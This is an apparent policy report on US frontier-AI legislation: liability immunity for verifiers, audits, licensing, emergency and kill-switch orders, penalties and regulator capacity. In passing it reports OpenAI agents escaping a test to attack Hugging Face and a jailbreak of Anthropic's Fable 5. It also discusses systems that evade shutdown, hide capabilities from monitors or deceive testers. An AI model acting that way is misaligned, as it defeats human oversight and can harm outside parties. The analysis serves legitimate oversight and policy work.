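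The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over losses resulting from the catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, even if the IVO had been careless. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by *willful misconduct*, a term the bill borrows from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A company that lost $2 billion of equipment in such a catastrophe could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

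An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's regulations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The injured person also could not demand the IVO's internal documents, which would usually be the best evidence of what the IVO knew, until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

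The bill nearly abolishes an IVO's liability, but the arguments for immunity only justify limiting it. Supporters of immunity argue that without it nobody would want to become an IVO. A firm that earned $30 million a year could not pay for a trillion-dollar loss, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Fear of lawsuits could also push an IVO to fail every model, however safe. Congress could instead let victims sue over gross negligence, with damages capped at several times the IVO's yearly fees. This would compensate few victims, but it would let a court examine what went wrong and give an IVO a reason to avoid carelessness as well as deliberate wrongdoing.

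The immunity does not cover the auditors who carry out compliance audits under section 4(c), so they could face more lawsuits than those it does cover, even though their work would be less speculative.

### Regulatory markets and their critics

The IVO scheme resembles the *regulatory markets* described by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in their 2023 paper of that name. In such a market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can deliver them. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

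Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialists and the speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators could pay competitive salaries and invest in new testing technology. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, made a similar case for SB 813 in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, describing a system in which the state sets goals and qualified experts verify whether AI systems meet them. A federal IVO would have less power than a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would assess and advise a developer instead of setting rules for it.

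The idea works best where failures are frequent enough to count. If a private regulator supervised self-driving cars, the government could compare its clients' crash rates with those of its rivals' clients every year. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose an IVO approves five models a year for five years, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the year after approval. There is a 78% chance that none will occur. If the risk were 0.1% per model, that chance would be 98%. The government could therefore learn very little about the IVO's quality from five years without a catastrophe.

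Competition could then reward leniency. Developers can easily compare IVOs on price, speed and how often they object, while the quality of an assessment may stay hidden for years. Credit-rating agencies show the danger. The American government officially recognized them, and the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid them. They gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Random assignment would remove much of this pressure, but also most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope will improve methods. IVOs could still compete for a larger share of assignments based on repeat checks.

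The business groups that opposed AB 1405 objected that there are too few auditors. In a letter quoted by the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others called the current system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits and a robust framework for auditors' conduct. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist specifically for the safety of frontier models. The people who understand these models best often work for the developers, used to work for them or own shares in them. The FRONTIER Act would exclude some of these people by requiring an IVO to be independent of the whole AI industry.

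This is a serious difficulty, but it results partly from having no audit requirement. Few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments should first try out a testing system and learn from it, because the right standards were not yet obvious. By June 2026 it was calling for compulsory tests. California's working groups and the delay before the Illinois audits give the auditing profession some time to develop.

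*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors, tries to supply part of the missing standard. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper argues that public reports cannot be enough, because much of the important information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. It concludes that auditors need secure access to this information to verify what developers claim and to judge developers' practices against outside standards.

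The paper also proposes four *AI assurance levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lowest level examine a particular system for a limited time, while those at the highest continuously verify the developer's conduct, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The higher levels depend on techniques that researchers have not fully developed.

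None of the American laws or bills requires an auditor to state a level of assurance. A regulator could fairly easily require this statement in audit reports, and it would help readers distinguish an audit based on two weeks of interviews from one based on six months inside the company. The law could then begin with audits that today's auditors can perform and raise the required level as their methods improve.

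## Licences, bans on release and emergency orders

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it but cannot keep it off the market. Doing that requires a legal power to stop the model, and American laws and proposals contain several such powers. The table lists them, along with registration, from least to most restrictive, based on how much a developer may do without the government's consent.

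| Measure | When it applies | What the developer needs to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Before operating | A filing and a fee | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) |
| Release standard | At release | Its own judgement that the risk is reasonable, which a court may reject | SB 1047; RAISE Act as first passed |
| Emergency order | At any time | Nothing, until the government acts | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
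| Approval before release | Between training and release | An official's consent | Anthropic's June 2026 framework, for models that fail its tests |
| Approval before training | Before the model exists | An official's consent | Possible under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after its pause |
| Ban | Always | Nothing is enough | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

None of the three state frontier laws now contains a release standard or anything stronger. By contrast, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

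### Why registration is not a licence

Under Section 4(k) of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts, and does not have to mention what its models can do. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has no power to refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous. A company that had just discovered that its model could help make a nerve agent could therefore file a statement and continue training.

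Registration is still useful in an emergency, when officials need to know whom to call. It would also reveal some changes of ownership, because a developer must renew its statement after any material change to it.

### The duty not to release a dangerous model

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar rule. Under both, the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval first, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer got it wrong.

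"Unreasonable" is a familiar term in negligence law, where courts weigh how likely and how serious a harm was against the burden of avoiding it. A release standard makes the release itself unlawful, whereas an ordinary negligence suit cannot be brought until someone is hurt.

Governor Newsom's veto ended California's version, and the March 2026 amendments deleted New York's. Their absence matters most when a developer has a lax safety framework. Suppose tests show that a model doubles biology graduates' success at weapons-related tasks, and the developer's framework permits release at that level with ordinary filters. Current state laws allow the developer to release the model if it follows its framework and reports the results honestly. Under the earlier standards, the attorney general could have argued that no reasonable company would release it.

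The best argument for deleting these bans is that nobody has settled what a reasonable risk is for a frontier model. A careful developer might learn only in court whether its release was reasonable, perhaps after a disaster, when any earlier decision looks worse. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of releases it would consider unreasonable. The states instead deleted the only rule that covered bad release decisions as well as bad documents.

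### From a licence to a testing programme

In September 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI legislation, proposing that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. To hold a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The licence would have applied mainly to the company, and the framework did not specify how safe each model had to be.

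Two years later the same senators proposed a weaker bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) bars developers from releasing a system unless they take part in the Energy Department's tests, but it sets no standard the system must meet.

Licensing would come later, if at all. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing, and update it every year. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This order makes sense because Congress could base any licensing rules on the test results.

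The bill may give the department more control than the lack of a pass mark suggests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers must supply information or face a penalty. A developer that thought a request excessive could not release its model without legal risk while disputing it. The department could therefore delay a release by requesting more information, although the bill limits requests to materials "necessary to carry out the program".

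The bill also sets no separate starting date for the ban on deployment, but it would give the department 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would make deployment illegal until there was a programme to join. A court would probably avoid that result, and Congress could remove the problem by starting the ban and the programme on the same day.

### Banning superintelligence

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The case for a ban is that nobody might be able to control such a system once it existed. It might deceive its testers, and an emergency order would come too late, so on this view the only safe time to stop it is before training.

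A ban must define clearly what it forbids. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Current frontier models already match skilled people at programming, mathematics and many written examinations, so a court could find that the ban applied to products already on sale.

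The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system qualifies only if it can work autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people across *most* domains, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A ban using that definition would be less likely to cover ordinary products, but regulators would have more to prove, and some of the evidence might appear only when the system was already dangerous.

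The Sanders bill's pause on advanced development would last until a new cabinet-level agency had its rules in place, and the summary gives no deadline for those rules. If Congress never funded the agency, the pause could last indefinitely. The agency's rules would determine whether developers needed approval before training, before release or both.

The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would have no direct control over developers abroad, so the bill calls for international agreements and export controls. The ban's strength therefore depends partly on foreign governments. If they refused to cooperate, the pause could allow a developer under weaker rules to take the lead.

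### How a federal emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let developers proceed without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an *imminent catastrophic risk*. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access. For example, it could limit a model's hacking functions to vetted companies and leave its other functions unrestricted.

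The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this by explaining in writing why there was no time. The table shows the latest dates if the developer received the order on March 1 and used all the time allowed.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
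|---|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days after issuing it | March 4 |
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after service | March 11 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the application | April 10 |
| Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it | 45 days after service | April 15 |
| Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue | July 14 |

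The provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision, so a quick hearing could shorten the process. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met or the imminent risk had passed. A developer could at any time ask the Secretary to lift an order and would get an answer within 14 days.

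These are substantial protections, but some are weaker than they look:

- The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published relevant methods, and section 8 does not require it to publish any. A Secretary who published nothing would have less to prove.
- At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary also decides the outcome, although a hearing officer may conduct the proceedings.
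- Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the order lapse on day 45, the developer might never get ordinary judicial review.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could suspend the order only after deciding that it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Courts can usually pause a government action earlier, when a challenger seems likely to win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Congress could allow this here without giving developers an automatic right to resume.

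### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without a law written for that purpose. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the case to a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised with the Treasury Secretary. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them.

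On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no way to identify foreign users in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

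Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Officials reportedly first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of the company's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for federal agencies, national laboratories and about 100 vetted American companies. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

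Section 8 would have improved this process by requiring the Secretary to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and give Anthropic the evidence at a hearing. It would also have required the Secretary to connect the jailbreak to a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, which might have been difficult if the flaw was as narrow as Anthropic claimed.

Section 8 might have made it harder to go to court. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued over the June controls. Under section 8, neither Anthropic nor a customer could have brought an ordinary challenge during a provisional order, and the episode lasted only 18 days.

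Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could cite another ground, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### Orders after an incident and orders from a judge

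The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a *covered incident* had occurred.

The bill covers some incidents even if they hurt no one, including a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Other unintended conduct counts if it kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. The bill could therefore apply to an early warning that fell far short of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

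| Feature | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covered incident that has already occurred |
| Model used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered |
| Review by the department | Decision within 30 days of an application | Decision within 5 days of a petition |
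| Review by a court | After a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| End date | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None |

The Kill Switch Act gives developers faster access to a court but no assurance that an order will end, because it contains no duty to lift one once the danger has passed. Congress could combine the best parts of both bills: the broader triggers, earlier court review and a fixed end date.

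The bill does not count anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could claim this exclusion. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It should state that the exclusion ends when a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

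If both bills passed as written, they might also conflict. Section 8 bars officials from using another law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. To restrict a model under that Act, Homeland Security would have to argue that it was responding to a past incident and that future risk was not a substantial part of its reason.

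Anthropic's draft bill would require a federal judge to agree before the government could block a model. This would protect a company from a hostile official better than a hearing inside the official's own department. It would also be slower, especially if a judge has to learn the technical background while a model is spreading through a network. As a compromise, Congress could borrow from the law on foreign intelligence surveillance, under which the Attorney General may authorise surveillance in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days. The Secretary could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a week.

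### Can anyone show that a catastrophe is imminent?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is ambiguous because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm. A model that could help terrorists next year arguably poses a present risk, even if no attack is near. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk. A court might instead decide that Congress meant danger in the near future.

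Suppose tests show that a model could help make a biological weapon, and experts put the chance of a successful attack at 0.5% over the next year. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance during a 45-day order is:

0.5% × 45 ÷ 365 = 0.06%

The risk might be serious enough to require better safeguards, but it is hard to call the attack impending. The government could point to events as well as a forecast, and its evidence would be much stronger, if intelligence officers found a group using the model to plan an attack, or if engineers saw a model moving unsupervised through a power company's network.

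The Hugging Face attack falls somewhere between these examples. If the Secretary had learned on July 10 that OpenAI's agents had escaped, that would have been good evidence of lost control, but much weaker evidence that the agents were about to do $1 billion in damage. A strict test of imminence might have required the government to wait for the attack.

An emergency order may be needed long before the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a developer may plan to publish a dangerous model's weights tomorrow, although nobody could build a weapon with them for a year. An order issued only when an attack was near would be useless, because the weights would already be public. Congress could solve this by defining imminence as a material risk that harm will occur, or become impossible to prevent, before the ordinary rules can deal with it. The Secretary would still have to show the underlying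 catastrophic risk, and could not use the power merely because normal regulation was slow.

### What an order can do about copied weights

An order against a developer would not remove a copy of its model that a thief had already made. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A thief could copy it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second in a little over two hours.

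After a model's weights are stolen or published, an order can still stop the developer from issuing new versions or helping others use the old one. But it would probably not bind a third party who had already downloaded the weights, and a criminal gang would ignore it in any case.

Kill-switch duties have the same problem. The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access and shut it down. A company can do this on its own servers. But if "shut down" also includes downloaded copies, no developer that publishes weights could comply, and the duty would in effect ban open release. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown duty to training and to models that the developer controlled. The Kill Switch Act leaves the details to regulations, so Homeland Security should state openly whether the duty covers downloaded copies.

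Even a rule requiring approval before release cannot stop someone from stealing the weights during training, so a regulator worried about theft has to examine security before the training run begins.

### The case for and against licensing

Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If an uplift trial is inconclusive, as in the earlier example, a government with only an emergency power would have to justify stopping the model on unclear evidence. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to resolve the doubt before it could proceed. This is fairer to the public because the developer has the model, data and money needed to settle the question.

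A licence works only if the developer can find out what counts as enough proof. If its conditions are impossible to meet, as with the demand for safeguards that nobody could ever get round, the licence becomes a ban. Secret conditions are little better. After the June controls, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". He had an interest in looser rules, but his criticism matches the public facts of the Anthropic case.

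Studies of drug regulation give some quantitative evidence on the effects of delay. Congress already required proof that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it began to require proof that they worked. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He attributed the fall to the law, though other causes may explain part of it. Philipson and colleagues (2008) examined a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. They estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

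These results support funding a licensing office properly and giving it deadlines, but they do not show that licensing frontier models would do more harm than it prevented. An unsafe drug mainly harms its users, and its sales can stop once evidence of harm appears. Neither study covered a risk like an engineered pandemic or released model weights that nobody can recall.

Licensing can also protect established companies. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and has no revenue would spend another $1 billion during a six-month wait, while a company that earns $200 billion a year would hardly be affected. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) measured a related effect in medical devices. The first company to bring a new type of device to market waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the company that followed it, and small firms were less likely to go first. She found that approval became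 faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. That finding supports writing the criteria before requiring the licence, as the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow.

Finally, a licensing office may fail to serve the public because its staff depend on developers for expertise and later for jobs, or because a president uses it to punish a company over an unrelated dispute. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted in June. The timing does not establish a motive, but a company that needed permission for every release would have good reason to avoid quarrelling with the government. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions and quick appeals would reduce both dangers.

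### The cost of stopping the wrong model

Any power to stop a model will sometimes stop a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and that holding back a harmless model costs the public $2 billion. The regulator can choose among three tests:

- a *lenient* test that stops half of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones;
- a *moderate* test that stops 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones;
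- a *strict* test that stops 95% of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones.

The best choice depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a $1 trillion loss if it is released. The table gives the expected cost of both kinds of mistake, in billions of dollars.

| Test | 0.5% chance of the loss | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lenient | 9 | 54 | 504 |
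| Moderate | 22 | 40 | 220 |
| Strict | 99 | 103 | 148 |

In the 5% column, the moderate test would on average miss 0.4 dangerous models, costing $20 billion, and stop 9.8 harmless ones, costing almost $20 billion. The moderate test does best at 5%, the lenient test at 0.5% and the strict test at 50%. People who agree about how accurate the tests are may therefore still disagree about licensing, because they expect different consequences from a mistake.

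Even with the moderate test, about 86% of the models that the regulator stopped would be harmless, because so few models are dangerous. Developers could point to a long list of unnecessary refusals, and the regulator could seldom prove that a refusal had prevented harm.

A regulator could instead withhold only a risky feature, or offer it only to vetted users. If each false alarm then cost $200 million instead of $2 billion, and the restriction prevented the catastrophe just as well, the strict test would cost about $15 billion in the 5% column, compared with $22 billion for the moderate one. The regulator can use a stricter test when false alarms cost less, which is a good reason to write partial restrictions into licences as well as emergency orders.

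## Penalties, enforcers and the capacity of regulators

A legal duty affects a developer's decisions only if breaking it is likely to cost more than obeying it. That depends on the chance that someone detects and punishes the violation, the size of the penalty, and whether an enforcer has the staff and powers to act.

### When a fine deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated the decision to break a law as a comparison of expected costs and gains. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters a violation if:

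probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the violation

A hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of $60 billion, or about $114,000 a minute. In its safety framework, it promises a month of tests before each release, but skipping them for one model would add $200 million to its profit.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Equivalent in revenue | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
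| California, one violation | $1 million | 9 minutes | None is high enough |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 26 minutes | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 2.2 days | 55% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue | $1.8 billion | 11 days | 11% |

A violation that is detected may still go unpunished. If there is a 50% chance that an official learns of the skipped tests, a 40% chance that the official then sues and an 80% chance of winning, the chance of punishment is 16%. The expected fine is then $58 million under the FRONTIER Act and $288 million in the EU, so only the European fine outweighs the gain. Both figures assume the maximum fine. At half the maximum, the expected European fine falls to $144 million, and the developer profits by skipping the tests.

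Better detection would help, but it cannot make up for a very low cap. If a compliance audit raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 90%, the expected fine under the FRONTIER Act would rise to $105 million, still about half the gain. The expected fine in California would be less than $300,000.

Companies also fear losing customers, staff and investors, so a $1 million fine may hurt them mainly through publicity. The fine itself matters more to smaller companies. For a developer just above the states' $500 million annual revenue threshold, it equals about 18 hours of revenue.

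### Who can impose the penalties

The table gives the maximum fines in California and New York, in the two main federal bills as introduced, and in the EU. The New York figures come from Davis Wright Tremaine.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who may seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
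| New York RAISE Act, disclosure statements | $1,000 a day | Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act, reports, audits and verifiers | $1 million a day per violation | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 a day | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million a day per violation | U.S. Attorney General |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million under the section on emergency orders | Secretary of Homeland Security |
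| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but would not owe the fine.

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation, but does not define which violations are continuing. A developer that files an incident report ten days late could plausibly owe $10 million. A developer that skips a promised test might owe $1 million if skipping it counts as a single violation, or $365 million if the violation continues until it runs the test a year later. In the example above, the fine could outweigh the gain only under the second reading.

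Some of the bill's duties carry no fine, apparently because of a drafting error. Section 5 lists the subsections whose violation costs a very large developer up to $1 million a day. The list includes subsection (k), which imposes no duty on developers, but omits (l), which requires them to keep records for five years, and (n), which requires them to show officials unredacted assessments. A court could order a developer to hand over the records, but that would not help if the developer had already destroyed them. The bill also sets no fine for an independent verification organization that lies in a report, although the organization could lose its licence, and lying to the federal government can be a crime under other laws.

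State attorneys general who opt in could sue under the FRONTIER Act, but the U.S. Attorney General could take over. A federal lawsuit would bar new state suits over the same violation and pause existing ones. A state could resume its case only if the federal one was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the state's case too, if a court entered it as a judgment.

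### Court orders, prison and private lawsuits

Fines alone may not make a company obey an emergency order. Suppose the order suspends a model that earns $30 million a day in profit. A company that ignored it would still keep $20 million a day after fines under the FRONTIER Act and $10 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The FRONTIER Act enforces emergency orders through the courts. If the Attorney General shows that a company has violated an emergency order or is about to, a judge must order it to comply, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Judges can punish continued defiance as contempt. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also face up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison may deter executives more than the daily fine, whose cost they can pass on to shareholders.

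The Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives has no criminal penalty. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek "appropriate relief" in court, which would probably include an order to comply.

The Act also would not treat "a technical defect that results in a violation" as a violation if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might owe nothing if it repaired the mechanism two weeks later. Congress should limit this exemption to defects that a company finds before they cause harm.

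Court orders are also the main remedy against a developer that refuses to register under the FRONTIER Act. The fine would be $3.65 million a year, which the hypothetical developer earns in revenue every 32 minutes. But the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce the ban on developing a model without registering, and a halt to training would cost the developer far more than the fine.

None of these texts lets members of the public sue a developer just for breaking its frontier AI duties. California makes an exception for employees who suffer retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would let people sue a verifier for wilful misconduct, but not the developer it assessed. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims, so this limit matters most when a violation has not yet hurt anyone. If the responsible attorney general ignores a missing safety framework, nobody else can ask a court to enforce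 the duty. Private lawsuits would reduce this dependence on one official, but they could produce many weak claims over paperwork, especially if each claim carried a large fixed payment.

### The offices that would do the work

| Office | Money and staff | Powers over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | State agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires | Receives reports; no general power to write rules |
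| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | Large developers pay its operating costs | Writes rules, monitors compliance, can require more information after an incident |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Can charge large developers for its costs | Receives incident reports, internal-use summaries and audits |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024 | Tests models by agreement; cannot fine |
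| Proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No funding in the bill beyond registration fees | Writes rules, licenses verifiers, can order extra assessments; cannot fine |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, with many duties besides frontier models | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine |

In California, Cal OES receives the information and the attorney general can sue. Cal OES has experience coordinating disaster responses, but it cannot clarify an unclear duty, because SB 53 gives it only a narrow power to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reports. A dispute over what a safety framework must contain therefore has to go to court or back to the legislature.

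New York's office starts in a better position. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that its parent department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so the department already has investigators and lawyers who deal with large companies. The new office can also write rules as problems appear. Each large developer is charged a share of the office's costs, which protects the office from a budget cut, although a regulator funded by a handful of companies may hesitate to upset them. That risk is smaller when the companies cannot choose how much or whom to pay.

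For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but does not regulate them, reports annual funding of £66 million. An American testing body with $10 million would have to choose which models to examine and how thoroughly.

The Kill Switch Act would give its duties to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The agency would have to write the first rules within 90 days and update them every year. It would have strong investigative powers, including subpoenas for documents and testimony. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power, so the office would rely on what developers, auditors and verifiers sent it. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but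 Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats had just elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

### The FRONTIER Act's unfunded office

Section 2(21) of the July bill, a definition, creates the post of Under Secretary and requires the Secretary of Commerce to fill it. No other section establishes an office, authorises money for it or lets it hire experts on special terms.

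The department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Appointment by the Secretary would be faster, but it would remove a public check on someone with great influence over the industry. The Constitution lets department heads appoint only "inferior" officers, so a developer facing an expensive rule might also sue, arguing that this official is too powerful to count as one. The government's best response would be that the Secretary supervises the official.

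Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to produce:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks;
- rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers, including their independence, methods and reports;
- criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties;
- a confidential system for reports of critical safety incidents;
- a confidential system for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk.

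The first three are regulations, and the bill requires the normal federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments and then issues a final rule. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the regulations would be due 180 days later, on August 28. An Under Secretary who started on April 30 would have 120 days. A 60-day comment period would leave 60 days to hire staff, draft three technical regulations, answer the comments and revise the drafts. The White House also reviews significant regulations, usually both before the proposal and before the final version, and may take up to 90 days each time, so two full reviews could take all 180 days.

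Missing the deadline would not necessarily suspend the developers' duties. Large developers would still need a framework a year after enactment, even if the minimum requirements did not exist. But verification could not begin, because the Under Secretary could not license anyone without rules.

The bill's sponsors had first proposed a better-equipped regulator. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), their June draft put CAISI's director in charge of licensing and overseeing verifiers. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate budget law. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows and given it wider power to charge fees. The draft's reporting and verification rules would have expired after three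 years, which might have discouraged people from leaving secure jobs to join the office or start a verification business.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. Congress could still fund the new office through the Commerce Department's ordinary budget, but the bill would not commit Congress to any amount. The fees in section 4(k) can cover only the cost of registration, so they could not pay someone to read an incident report or examine a verifier's methods.

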